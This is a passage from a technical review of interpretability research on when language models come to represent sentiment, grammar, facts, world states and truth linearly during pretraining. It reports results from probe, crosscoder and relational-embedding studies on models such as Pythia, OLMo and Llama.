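Researchers have studied sentiment for longer than the other concepts. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a single neuron that tracked sentiment in an older kind of network. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in two families of fully trained models, GPT-2 and Pythia. They applied five methods to a small set of positive and negative adjectives. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the directions from a linear probe and from the difference of means had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. The two least similar directions from the five methods had a similarity of 0.73, while random directions had similarities close to 0.

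The direction also affected the output. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer of Pythia-2.8B cut accuracy from 100% to 62% on film reviews that the model had originally classified correctly, with guessing at 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Nearly half of the loss came from commas alone, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model had copied the sentiment of the preceding phrase onto the comma and used it later.

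Tigges and colleagues also found that context can reverse a word's position along the sentiment direction. In "don't doubt it", for example, "doubt" starts on the negative side in the early layers of GPT-2 and ends on the positive side by layer 10. Across 27 such phrases, 78% to 100% of the words switched sides, depending on the method used to find the direction.

A fully trained model therefore represents at least two kinds of sentiment: the tone of individual words and the tone of the phrase they form. The sentiment pairs used to test OLMo 2 differ in one adjective, so the onset at step 2,000 probably marks when word-level sentiment becomes readable. Probing commas or negated words at successive checkpoints would show when phrase-level sentiment becomes readable.

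Pythia's checkpoints would suit that experiment, but no published study appears to have used them to find when sentiment becomes readable. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compared Pythia models of different sizes, not checkpoints from different points in training. It transferred a sentiment probe from the 70-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one without new labels. The transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.885 for a probe trained directly on the larger model. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found that different emotions become steerable at different checkpoints.

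Even in a fully trained model, a single sentiment direction captures only part of the difference between positive and negative texts. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference between positive and negative texts pointed almost the same way across tones and audiences. But for an individual pair of texts, this shared direction typically accounted for 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Some of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. The point in pretraining when a sentiment probe starts to work therefore marks when the shared part forms, and the rest could form earlier or later.

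Grammar and sentiment become readable in the reverse order in BERT, an older kind of model that learns by filling in missing words. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) followed nine tasks through five BERT training runs. Probes for parts of speech came within 10% of their final score in the first 10,000 of two million steps. Probes for sentiment also improved early, but they improved again after 100,000 steps.

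The results probably differ because sentiment needs context in one set of tests and grammar needs it in the other. Most words have one usual part of speech, and part-of-speech probes scored above 60% even on the untrained networks. The sentiment labels came from film reviews, where negation and contrast often decide the verdict. In the OLMo 2 tests, a single word can reveal the sentiment, but judging the grammar requires the whole sentence. Both results fit a rule that probes can read a label earlier in training when single words are enough to reveal it.

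### Grammar without labels

Probes find only the concepts that a researcher has labelled. A crosscoder instead searches for directions without labels, and it does so in several checkpoints at once. It takes the activations a_c that the same token produces at each checkpoint c and computes one shared list of feature strengths f, most of which are zero:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c a_c + b)

It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation from that list:

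â_c = D_c f + d_c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b and d. Each column of D_c is the direction of one feature at checkpoint c. If the column is close to zero, the feature doesn't exist at that checkpoint, so the column's length across checkpoints shows when the feature forms and fades.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study subject-verb agreement. They first tested whether Pythia-1B preferred the correct verb form. It did so about 50% of the time after 128 million tokens, no better than chance, and more than 90% of the time after 4 billion. It learned easier cases, such as irregular plurals, by 1 billion tokens, before sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb. In the first OLMo 1B, the main changes came at about 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens.

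Four billion tokens is much earlier than the 12.6 billion at which grammar became readable in OLMo 2 1B, though the gap is only approximate because the models and tests differ. Still, a model can't reliably choose the right verb without some representation of whether the subject is singular or plural. The later figure therefore probably marks when a general signal that a sentence is well formed became strong enough to remain detectable after averaging over all tokens and layers. A model can use particular rules of grammar long before that.

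To find out which features mattered for agreement, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much deleting each one would shift the model from the right verb towards the wrong one. They then computed how a feature's effect is divided among the checkpoints:

share at c = |effect at c| / Σ |effect at each checkpoint|

One Pythia-1B feature responds to the letters "-ans", as in "vans". Its shares were 0.53 at 1 billion tokens, 0.33 at 4 billion and 0.15 at 286 billion. At the same three points, a feature for plural nouns that describe people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and a feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Features for grammatical categories replaced detectors of particular word pieces, and this continued long after accuracy on the task had levelled off. The researchers named the features by reading the texts that activated them most, which involves some judgement,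 and they estimated the effects from gradients instead of deleting every feature.

A second crosscoder study, *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025), covers many more features. It uses crosscoders trained on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Most features that were not already present in the random weights began to form around step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). Features that respond to the preceding word appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that depend on wider context mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (21 to 210 billion tokens). *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found a similar progression in Pythia-410M, from features for single tokens to features for groups of related tokens.

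Simple features tend to emerge before complex ones, but there are many exceptions. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. The ratings correlated (r = 0.31) with when each feature reached its peak strength, so complexity accounts for about 10% of the variation in timing.

In the same study, the directions of most features changed sharply around step 1,000, so those before and after it were almost perpendicular. They rotated more slowly afterwards and stayed recognisably similar until the end of training. A direction extracted from Pythia before about 2 billion tokens would therefore probably be useless later in training, even if the concept was already readable.

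### Fragility after accuracy levels off

Probe accuracy for loaded words barely changes after step 4,000, but the representation behind it might. To detect such changes, Reblitz-Richardson adds random noise to the activations before the probe reads them:

h̃ = h + s ε

Here ε is a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and s sets the strength of the noise. The critical noise is the value of s at which the probe's accuracy collapses, so a representation with low critical noise is fragile.

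In the earlier example with four reviews, the probe's score was the dot product with (1, 2), the threshold was 8, and the review of the excellent soup scored 9. Noise of strength s changes that score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2.24s, so the classification almost never flips at s = 0.1 but flips about a third of the time at s = 1. Classifications are more robust to noise when the text's score is further from the threshold. They are also more robust when many of the activation's numbers encode the concept, because independent errors in those numbers partly cancel out.

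For loaded words in OLMo 2 1B, accuracy and critical noise developed as follows:

| Step | Mean accuracy | Critical noise, early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.94 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.95 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

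The early layers became much more fragile while accuracy stayed level. The late layers remained at 10, which seems to be the highest strength tested, so this measure can also reach a ceiling.

These figures depend on the length of the activations. If every activation in the soup example were ten times as long, noise of strength 1 would almost never change the verdict, yet accuracy without noise would be the same. Deeper layers have longer activations because each layer adds to the running sum. In the first version of the paper, Reblitz-Richardson acknowledged this problem but hadn't tested it. The revised version scales the noise to the typical activation size in each layer, which removes most of the difference between early and late layers. It recommends unscaled noise only for comparisons within a layer. Comparing checkpoints within a layer still requires care, because activations also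 change in length during training.

Moral meaning in context also became more fragile. Its mean critical noise fell from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000, a much larger change than the variation between splits. The representation may have weakened as training continued, or a probe with an accuracy of only 0.77 may have less accuracy to lose before it fails. In OLMo 3 7B, by contrast, critical noise for loaded words rose from 2.7 in the untrained network to 5.1 at step 353,000 and then held steady to the end of the run, though this is based on five checkpoints.

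Evidence from BERT supports the broader claim that representations keep changing after accuracy levels off. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations:

codelength = bits to correct the probe's predictions + bits to describe the probe

A concept that is easy to read needs only a simple probe and few corrections, and therefore has a short codelength. The probe's score for parts of speech stopped improving at about 10,000 steps, but codelength kept falling, so parts of speech were still becoming easier to read. This is the opposite of the change in OLMo 2's early layers.

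Reblitz-Richardson also used fragility to compare training data. The experiment started from the step-1,000 checkpoint and continued training on three small collections of text with LoRA, which trains a few added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

| Training text | Tokens | Final accuracy | Final critical noise | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 247,000 | 0.74 | 7.38 | 4.3 to 4.0 |
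| Moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong" | 500,000 | 0.75 | 5.63 | 5.5 to 1.0 |
| Writings of Darwin | 420,000 | 0.75 | 6.94 | 5.0 to 4.4 |

Accuracy was nearly identical, but the plain moral statements left the representation of loaded words more fragile, with dips in 10 of 16 layers, compared with 6 for the fables and 7 for Darwin. This comparison holds the layer and the amount of training constant, so activation length is less of a problem here. According to the revised version, the three collections still differ in fragility.

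Moral content can't explain the difference by itself, because the fables and Darwin gave similar results. The moral statements were also highly repetitive because they came from a few sentence templates, and the steep fall in loss suggests that the model memorised them. The experiment didn't include equally repetitive sentences about a neutral subject, which would have shown whether repetition alone makes the representation fragile.

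## When do facts and states of the world become linear, and how often must the data state them?

Each concept so far has had two opposed values, such as loaded and neutral, which a single direction can separate. A fact such as "The capital of France is Paris" links a subject (France) to an object (Paris) through a relation (capital). A single direction can't represent this relation because almost every country has a different capital, but a matrix can convert the activation for any country into the activation for its capital.

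### Relations as linear maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether language models get from subject to object in roughly this way. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the activation after the last layer at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Everything the model computes between the two is a function of s and the surrounding text c:

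o = F(s, c)

F runs through many non-linear layers. The researchers approximate it with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

o ≈ W s + b

They calculate W from the model itself, without training anything:

1. Choose eight subject-object pairs from the relation. For each one, write a prompt that includes the other seven as examples.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record s_i and F(s_i).
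3. Compute the Jacobian J_i, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry gives the change in one number of o per small change in one number of s.
4. Average over the eight prompts: W = mean(J_i) and b = mean(F(s_i) − J_i s_i).

If F were exactly affine, all eight Jacobians would be identical and the map would fit every other subject perfectly. The further F is from affine, the more the Jacobians differ and the worse their average works on a ninth subject. In practice the slopes are too small, partly because the model rescales activations between layers, so the researchers multiply W by a constant β (2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters). They call the result a linear relational embedding.

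A linear relational embedding is computed from the model's own derivatives, so unlike a linear probe, it can't learn the task by itself. It also tests the stronger claim that the model's own processing of s is close to linear, whereas a probe tests only whether the answer is readable from s.

### Faithfulness and causality

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same next token, whether or not that token is correct. If the model wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a faithful map also gives Sydney.

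Causality tests the map in reverse. To make the model answer with a different object o′, the researcher solves for the change in s that should produce it:

Δs = W⁻¹ (o′ − o)

Suppose activations have only two numbers, W has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), and b = (1, 0). France, at (2, 1), maps to (4, 2), and Japan, at (0, 3), maps to (4, 6). The difference between the two outputs is (0, 4). Multiplying it by the inverse of W gives Δs = (−2, 2), and adding Δs to France gives (0, 3). The edit succeeds if the model now outputs Tokyo as the capital of France. Causality is the share of such edits that succeed. In this example, the edited activation is identical to Japan's. In a real model, the researchers invert only the directions that W amplifies most, so most of the subject's activation stays the same.

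Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model answered correctly. Faithfulness in GPT-J exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. A model can therefore recall a fact without a linear map for it. The same method worked poorly on the word vectors at the bottom of the network, so the early layers must first add information about the subject.

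### Counting the facts in the training data

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked whether the training data explains which relations have good maps. They used 25 factual relations, including capitals, currencies and people's mothers, with 10,488 different subjects and objects. They left out the relation between landmarks and their continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica.

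The team studied GPT-J and updated versions of the first OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters. They tested OLMo at eight checkpoints, after 41, 104, 209, 419, 628 and 838 billion tokens and after 1 and 2 trillion. They reconstructed OLMo's training batches to count how often each subject and its object had appeared in the same training sequence by each checkpoint. GPT-J's batches weren't available, so they tested only its final checkpoint and counted documents containing both the subject and the object in its whole training collection, the Pile. On OLMo's data, the two ways of counting agreed closely.

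They fitted each map on the same eight examples at every checkpoint, even where the model answered them wrongly, and found that this barely affected the maps' quality. Their main measure was causality. Faithfulness can mislead early in training, because a model may give the same word for nearly every subject. A map that always outputs that word is then almost perfectly faithful.

Causality correlated strongly with the average co-occurrence count of a relation (r = 0.82). The correlations with how often subjects and objects appeared separately were weaker, at 0.66 and 0.59. Average causality exceeded 0.9, which the team treats as nearly perfect linearity, once a relation's pairs had co-occurred on average about:

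- 1,000 times in OLMo 7B
- 2,000 times in GPT-J
- 4,000 times in OLMo 1B

Co-occurrence counts can only grow during training, so training time alone could make counts correlate with causality. Comparing relations at the same checkpoint removes this problem. After just 41 billion tokens, relations with high enough counts were very likely to have good maps, while rarer relations still lacked them much later. The count therefore predicts linearity better than the stage of training does.

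### From a rate to a predicted onset

These thresholds make it possible to estimate an onset from the data alone. If a relation's pairs co-occur on average r times per billion tokens and the threshold is N, the predicted onset in billions of tokens is

T = N / r

The first three rates below are invented. The last comes from OLMo 7B's full training data of roughly two trillion tokens, in which a star and its constellation co-occurred about 21 times on average.

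| Co-occurrences per billion tokens | Predicted onset, OLMo 7B | Predicted onset, OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 billion tokens | 80 billion |
| 5 | 200 billion | 800 billion |
| 0.5 | 2 trillion | 8 trillion |
| 0.0105 (constellations) | 95 trillion | 381 trillion |

The relation in the first row would already be linear at the study's first OLMo 7B checkpoint, at 41 billion tokens, so its onset could lie anywhere before that. The relation in the second row would first count as linear at the 209-billion-token checkpoint. The third would become linear only at the end of OLMo 7B's training, and never in OLMo 1B. For constellations, the formula predicts no linear map in either model, and OLMo 7B reached a causality of only 44% on them.

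The estimate is rough because it depends on the chosen threshold of 0.9 and assumes that each relation appears at a steady rate. Relations do appear steadily in well-shuffled data, so the study couldn't test whether 1,000 mentions packed into a short stretch of training work as well as 1,000 spread over months.

### Limits of the threshold

The count is an average over the pairs in a relation, so the result doesn't mean that a model needs 1,000 mentions of each fact. If one pair co-occurs 9,100 times and nine others 100 times each, the average is 1,000. Co-occurrences also don't always state the fact. For example, a sequence about a film festival may contain both "France" and "Paris" without mentioning capitals. Merullo and colleagues rely on earlier research that found co-occurrence to be a good proxy for factual statements.

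High counts make a linear map very likely, but some relations have good maps below the threshold. This fits the researchers' statement in the abstract that the maps form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above it. Their conclusion that frequencies below a certain level "will not yield" linear relational embeddings is stronger than the data support.

The relationship is also much weaker outside factual knowledge, with a correlation of 0.42 for eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin. Counts may be a poor proxy here, since a text can explain what a historian does without using the exact phrase "researching history". Safety-relevant concepts resemble subject-object pairs even less, and a later section examines whether frequency explains their order.

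Linearity and accuracy usually rise together, but either can come first. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B placed 84% of stars in the right constellation despite the poor map. For foods and their countries of origin, the map reached 65% causality when accuracy was only 42%. In the final model, causality and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points on average.

If frequency shapes linearity, the quality of a map should help predict how often an object appeared in training. The team trained a regression to make this prediction from OLMo's maps and word probabilities, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression that used only word probabilities and 31% for always guessing the average. Some estimates were far off, such as 974,550 appearances for the constellation Boötes, which appeared 2,817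 times.

None of this establishes that frequency causes linearity, because common facts also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as appearing in more varied sentences. Proving a causal effect would require pretraining models on data that changed how often facts appear, which the team considered too expensive.

There is still reason to expect an effect. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that the stored vectors of frequent words reach their final arrangement sooner than those of rare words, even though the vectors of frequent words change less with each occurrence. A map from subject to object is unlikely to stabilize while the vectors it connects are still changing.

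### Frequency or salience

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) later found a weaker link with frequency in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They fitted maps for 28 relations in the finished OLMo 3 7B, and the maps' faithfulness correlated at 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the frequency of the object.

The researchers had a better predictor of faithfulness, which they call the entity lens. It uses the prompt "[subject] is known for", which doesn't mention the relation. They average the Jacobians for other subjects of the same type, such as other countries, and apply the result to the subject's activation. This ranks the words that the model associates with the subject. A relation scores high if the model's answer typically ranks near the top. These scores correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, so the researchers propose that a relation is linear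 to the extent that its answer is salient for the subject. For example, a country's capital is salient for the country, but the name of a person's mother is rarely salient for the person.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their numbers, because their methods differed. Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness and used whole-document counts, rank correlations and a single checkpoint. Merullo and colleagues measured causality, used counts from training sequences, and covered a much wider range of exposure because some of their checkpoints came from early in training. Faithfulness is also easier to achieve when a relation has few possible answers. The map from names to their typical gender scored well above what salience predicted, since there were only two possible answers.

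Scoring only the first token adds more noise. For the relation between people and their universities, OLMo 3's first predicted token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, which doesn't identify a university. Two relations about presidents and years initially had perfect faithfulness because both the map and the model had predicted only the space before the number. Correct scoring lowered their faithfulness to 0.74 and 0.79.

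Frequency might also work through salience, because text is a model's only source for what a country is known for. Another result from the same study fits this idea. Among countries whose capital isn't their largest city, the map for capitals was right for seven of nine well-known countries but only five of 13 that appear less often in text. For Ivory Coast and Morocco it gave Paris, a city that text often mentions alongside them. But only co-occurrence counts can forecast an onset, because they are available before training starts, whereas the entity lens comes from the same model as the maps it predicts. In six other models the lens's correlation with faithfulness ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, and in Qwen3 8B decoding the subject's activation into words predicted faithfulness better, with a correlation of 0.79.

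### The Othello board

The training text states the facts above, but a model can also develop linear representations of things its data never states. The clearest example is the Othello network mentioned earlier, whose training data lists moves such as "A4" but never describes the board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change colour, so the network has to work out which discs have flipped to predict legal moves.

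*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the network and used small neural networks as probes to read its board. These probes had an error of 26.2% on an untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one, while linear probes did badly, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). The network therefore seemed to represent the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned that conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by using the "mine" and "yours" labels already described.

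| Probe | Accuracy, earliest layer | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Neural network, black or white | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9% | 99.6% |
| Linear, on an untrained network | 37.0% | 37.0% |

All the probes also had to recognise empty squares. Always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game scores 61.8%.

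The labels make such a difference because a black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is. To recover the disc's colour, a probe has to combine its label with whose turn it is. A weighted sum cannot do this because it cannot count "mine" as evidence for black on one turn and for white on the next. A neural network probe can learn the combination, which explains why it succeeded. The relative labels also suit the game because they let the same rule for legal moves apply to both players.

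*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared these scores with a lexical floor adapted to Othello, which is the accuracy of a classifier that received information about who had placed each disc but never simulated a flip. For black and white, the floor was 80% and the linear probe scored 74%, so the probe gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. For "mine" and "yours", the floor was 81% and the probe scored 99%, which leaves little doubt that the network represents the effect of flips linearly.

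The network also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the corresponding direction to the activations, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. Late in the game, however, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board state. It probably has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty.

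No published study appears to show when the board becomes linear during training. The existing comparison covers only an untrained and a finished network, and the "when" in *Emergent World Representations* refers to the point in a game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) varied the size of the network instead. A network with four layers and one attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) represented the board about as well as the full network, which has eight layers and eight heads. These networks take little compute to train, so a researcher could save many checkpoints to find out whether the board becomes linear before, during or after the network learns to make legal moves.

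### Places and dates

Language models also encode where places are and when events happened. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of tens of thousands of places through Llama-2 and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of each name. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in unseen places' coordinates that a probe predicts. R² is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average location and 1 for a probe that predicts perfectly.

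Place names themselves contain a lot of information about location, since names ending in "-ville" or "-grad" cluster in certain regions. Garg measured how well a classifier could predict a place's coordinates from short strings of letters in its name.

| Places | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | Letters in the name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| United States | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
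| New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

For the world and the United States, the models clearly encode more about location than the spelling of place names does. For New York City they may not, because even the larger model's score is within the margin of error of the spelling-based score. Many of the city's places are obscure schools, churches and housing projects, so this result fits the idea that models need many mentions of a place to locate it. Dates gave similar results. In the 70B model, R² was 0.84 for the death years of historical figures, 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books, and 0.75 for the dates of news headlines.

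A probe could score well on the world map even if the model encoded only each place's country, because the probe could learn from its training labels where each country is and put every town in the middle of the right one. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark removed whole countries from the probe's training data. For each place, they calculated the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. The average rose from 0.07 to 0.16 in the 70B model, still far better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The probe tended to get the missing countries' relative positions right but not their exact locations. The model therefore probably encodes some geography beyond country membership, though it could be using larger regions.

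All these results come from finished models, and no study appears to have measured when the map forms during training. The closest evidence is that probes worked much better on Llama-2 than on Pythia, which Gurnee and Tegmark suspect is due to the amount of training data (2 trillion tokens against 300 billion). Model size can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-2 7B and Pythia-6.9B have almost the same number of parameters, but the two model families also differ in data quality. Repeating the probes on Pythia's checkpoints would show whether the map keeps improving throughout training or levels off early.

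### Comparing countries

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed knowledge of this kind through training, but they studied models' answers instead of their activations. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France appears three times as often in the training data. A model could answer by area, by how often it has seen each name, or by the order of the names in the question.

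At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the model's choice from three quantities:

- the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' counts so far
- a constant preference for the first or last name
- the logarithm of the ratio of the true areas

They then removed one quantity at a time and recorded how much worse the regression became. A large drop in fit means the quantity is important for explaining the model's answers. They showed the model every pair in both orders to distinguish a preference for a country from a preference for a position.

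The strongest evidence comes from small models (163 million parameters) trained from scratch with two passes over about a billion tokens of ordinary text. This was mixed with varying amounts of artificial text that correctly compared countries. In every run, frequency was the first quantity to explain the models' answers. Its influence peaked at step 200 (52 million tokens) and faded by step 1,000, after which the results depended on the amount of artificial text.

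| Share of artificial comparisons | Preference for a position | True area explains the answers |
|---|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | lasts to the end | never |
| 0.1% | brief | from about step 2,500 (655 million tokens) |
| 1% | absent | within the first 1,000 steps (262 million tokens) |

A hundred thousand tokens of comparisons per pass were too few, but a million were enough. Because the researchers changed the data themselves, this is causal evidence of a kind that the study of linear relational embeddings lacks. The models also did more than memorise individual comparisons. In a further run at 1%, the researchers withheld a fifth of the country pairs, and area came to explain the model's answers to those too. The countries in those pairs still appeared in other comparisons, though, so the model could have learned to rank countries without learning their areas.

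Ordinary text mentions a few countries often and most rarely. When the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early reliance on frequency weakened and true area mattered sooner. Selecting text this way also changes its subject matter, which could explain some of the effect.

The same order appeared in OLMo 2, without any artificial comparisons. At the first checkpoint of the 32B model, after 9 billion tokens, frequency best explained the answers in 15 of 18 types of comparison, which also covered people, films, universities and US states. The 15 included eight of the nine types where the correct answer is the smaller, poorer or earlier option, so choosing the more frequent name is usually wrong. When the team reran the start of the 1B model's training, frequency already dominated most comparisons by step 200.

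True area began to explain the answers much later, at about 400 billion tokens in the 32B model and about 1 trillion in the 13B model. It never did in the 1B and 7B models, even after about 4 trillion tokens. Model size had a similar effect in the work on linear relational embeddings, where OLMo 1B needed about four times as many co-occurrences as OLMo 7B.

These dates mark when a model starts to answer from true values, which may be long after the values become readable. To answer correctly, a model must recall two areas, compare them and turn the result into a name. If any step fails, this test cannot show whether the model represents the areas. Training linear probes for area on the same OLMo 2 checkpoints would show whether the 7B model lacks the areas or represents them but fails to compare them.

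## When does a general direction for truth appear?

A model has learned that Paris is the capital of France if it gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". It can do this without representing whether a finished sentence is true. A direction for truth about capitals also requires the model's activations after false statements, such as "The capital of France is Lima", to differ in a consistent way from those after true ones. True and false statements about birthplaces might differ along another direction. A general direction for truth separates true from false statements across topics, including statements that contain "not". A model could acquire the fact, the direction for one topic and the general direction at different points in pretraining, so a date for "truth" is hard to interpret unless the study specifies which of the three it tested.

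### Why negation is a demanding test

Suppose a model represents only whether a statement's subject and object are closely associated (1 or −1) and whether the statement contains "not" (1 or 0).

| Statement | Association | Negation | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | true |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 0 | false |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | false |
| Paris is not in Japan | −1 | 1 | true |

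A probe trained on the two statements without "not" learns association, which is enough to separate them. It then gets both negated statements wrong, so its AUROC on them is 0.

Training the probe on all four statements doesn't help. If the probe gives association the weight w and negation the weight v, the two true statements score w and v − w, and the two false ones score −w and v + w. Both pairs add up to v, so no threshold can separate the true statements from the false ones. The model itself has to combine association and negation into truth before a linear probe can read it, as with the colour of the discs in Othello.

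### Generality and model size

The best-known evidence for a general truth direction comes from fully trained models of different sizes. Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simple statements for *The Geometry of Truth* about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers, along with negated and compound versions. They recorded the activations of three Llama 2 models, mostly at each statement's final full stop.

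The number statements show the effect of model size most clearly. In the 7B model, they clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was the reverse of the direction for "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, the two directions were the same. Probes trained on both kinds of number statement classified over 95% of the Spanish vocabulary statements correctly in the 13B and 70B models.

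The models linearly represent something about truth beyond how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training other probes to tell likely from unlikely text. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability conflict. For plain statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the 70B model gave the text. For the negated versions, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" remains the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in".

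Steering gave less clear-cut results. The researchers showed the 13B model a statement about Spanish vocabulary and asked it to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added a truth direction to the activations of false statements and measured how much of the gap between false and true statements this closed:

effect = (steered false − false) / (true − false)

Each term is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". A difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations closed 85% of the gap, although it came from a different topic. But a direction for likely text closed 70%. Truth and text probability correlate at 0.95 for these statements, so the experiment can't separate the two well.

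Marks and Tegmark conclude that truth representations become more general as models get larger, but they didn't test checkpoints from pretraining. The statements they used are also uncontroversial, so the direction could represent what people commonly believe rather than what is true.

### Negation in newer models

The same reversal can occur inside a single model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements. The probes were nearly perfect on these statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0. Probes in the middle layers transferred well to negation but still failed on harder tasks.

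Some models finish pretraining without passing this transfer test. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) measured d′, which is how many standard deviations the average score of true statements is above that of false ones. When a probe trained on simple statements was applied to negated ones, d′ was −1.28 in the OLMo 2 base model, so the probe tended to score false statements higher than true ones. After supervised fine-tuning, d′ was 0.69. But other probes in the study separated true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, including the base models.

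When a general direction appears therefore depends on how researchers look for it. A probe trained on a narrow set of statements may learn an association and fail on other statements, even if a probe trained on varied statements would find a direction that works for all of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B probes trained on sycophantic falsehoods didn't transfer to five other types of true and false statement, but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Bao and colleagues suspected that transfer to negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

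The closest evidence on when negation develops comes from a model's answers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not". During OLMo 2's pretraining, accuracy on the negated prompts first fell, then rose and levelled off, as one would expect if the model learned associations before it learned to reverse them.

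Even the fully trained OLMo 2 preferred the right answer on only 54% of the negated prompts, compared with 96% of the others. But adding "not" shifted its preference in the right direction 98% of the time. Stopping attention in the later layers from carrying information between words raised accuracy on the negated prompts to 69%. So the model had processed the negation, but its later layers partly overrode the result.

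### Why predicting text could create a truth direction

Pretraining doesn't label sentences as true or false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that models still learn a truth direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to call the Earth flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

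The paper's evidence from real text is thin. In 2,913 news articles, annotators marked 2.1% of the events described with certainty as not having happened. Two events from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as chance would predict. But annotators would also mark a strike this way if an article truthfully reported that it did not take place, so the result measures how often denials occur together more than how often falsehoods do.

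A test on Llama-3-8B supports the idea better. The model had to complete statements about which language a person speaks. The right answer was about 4.5 times as probable after two true statements as after two false ones, so the model adjusts its predictions based on whether the preceding statements are true.

### How much the loss falls

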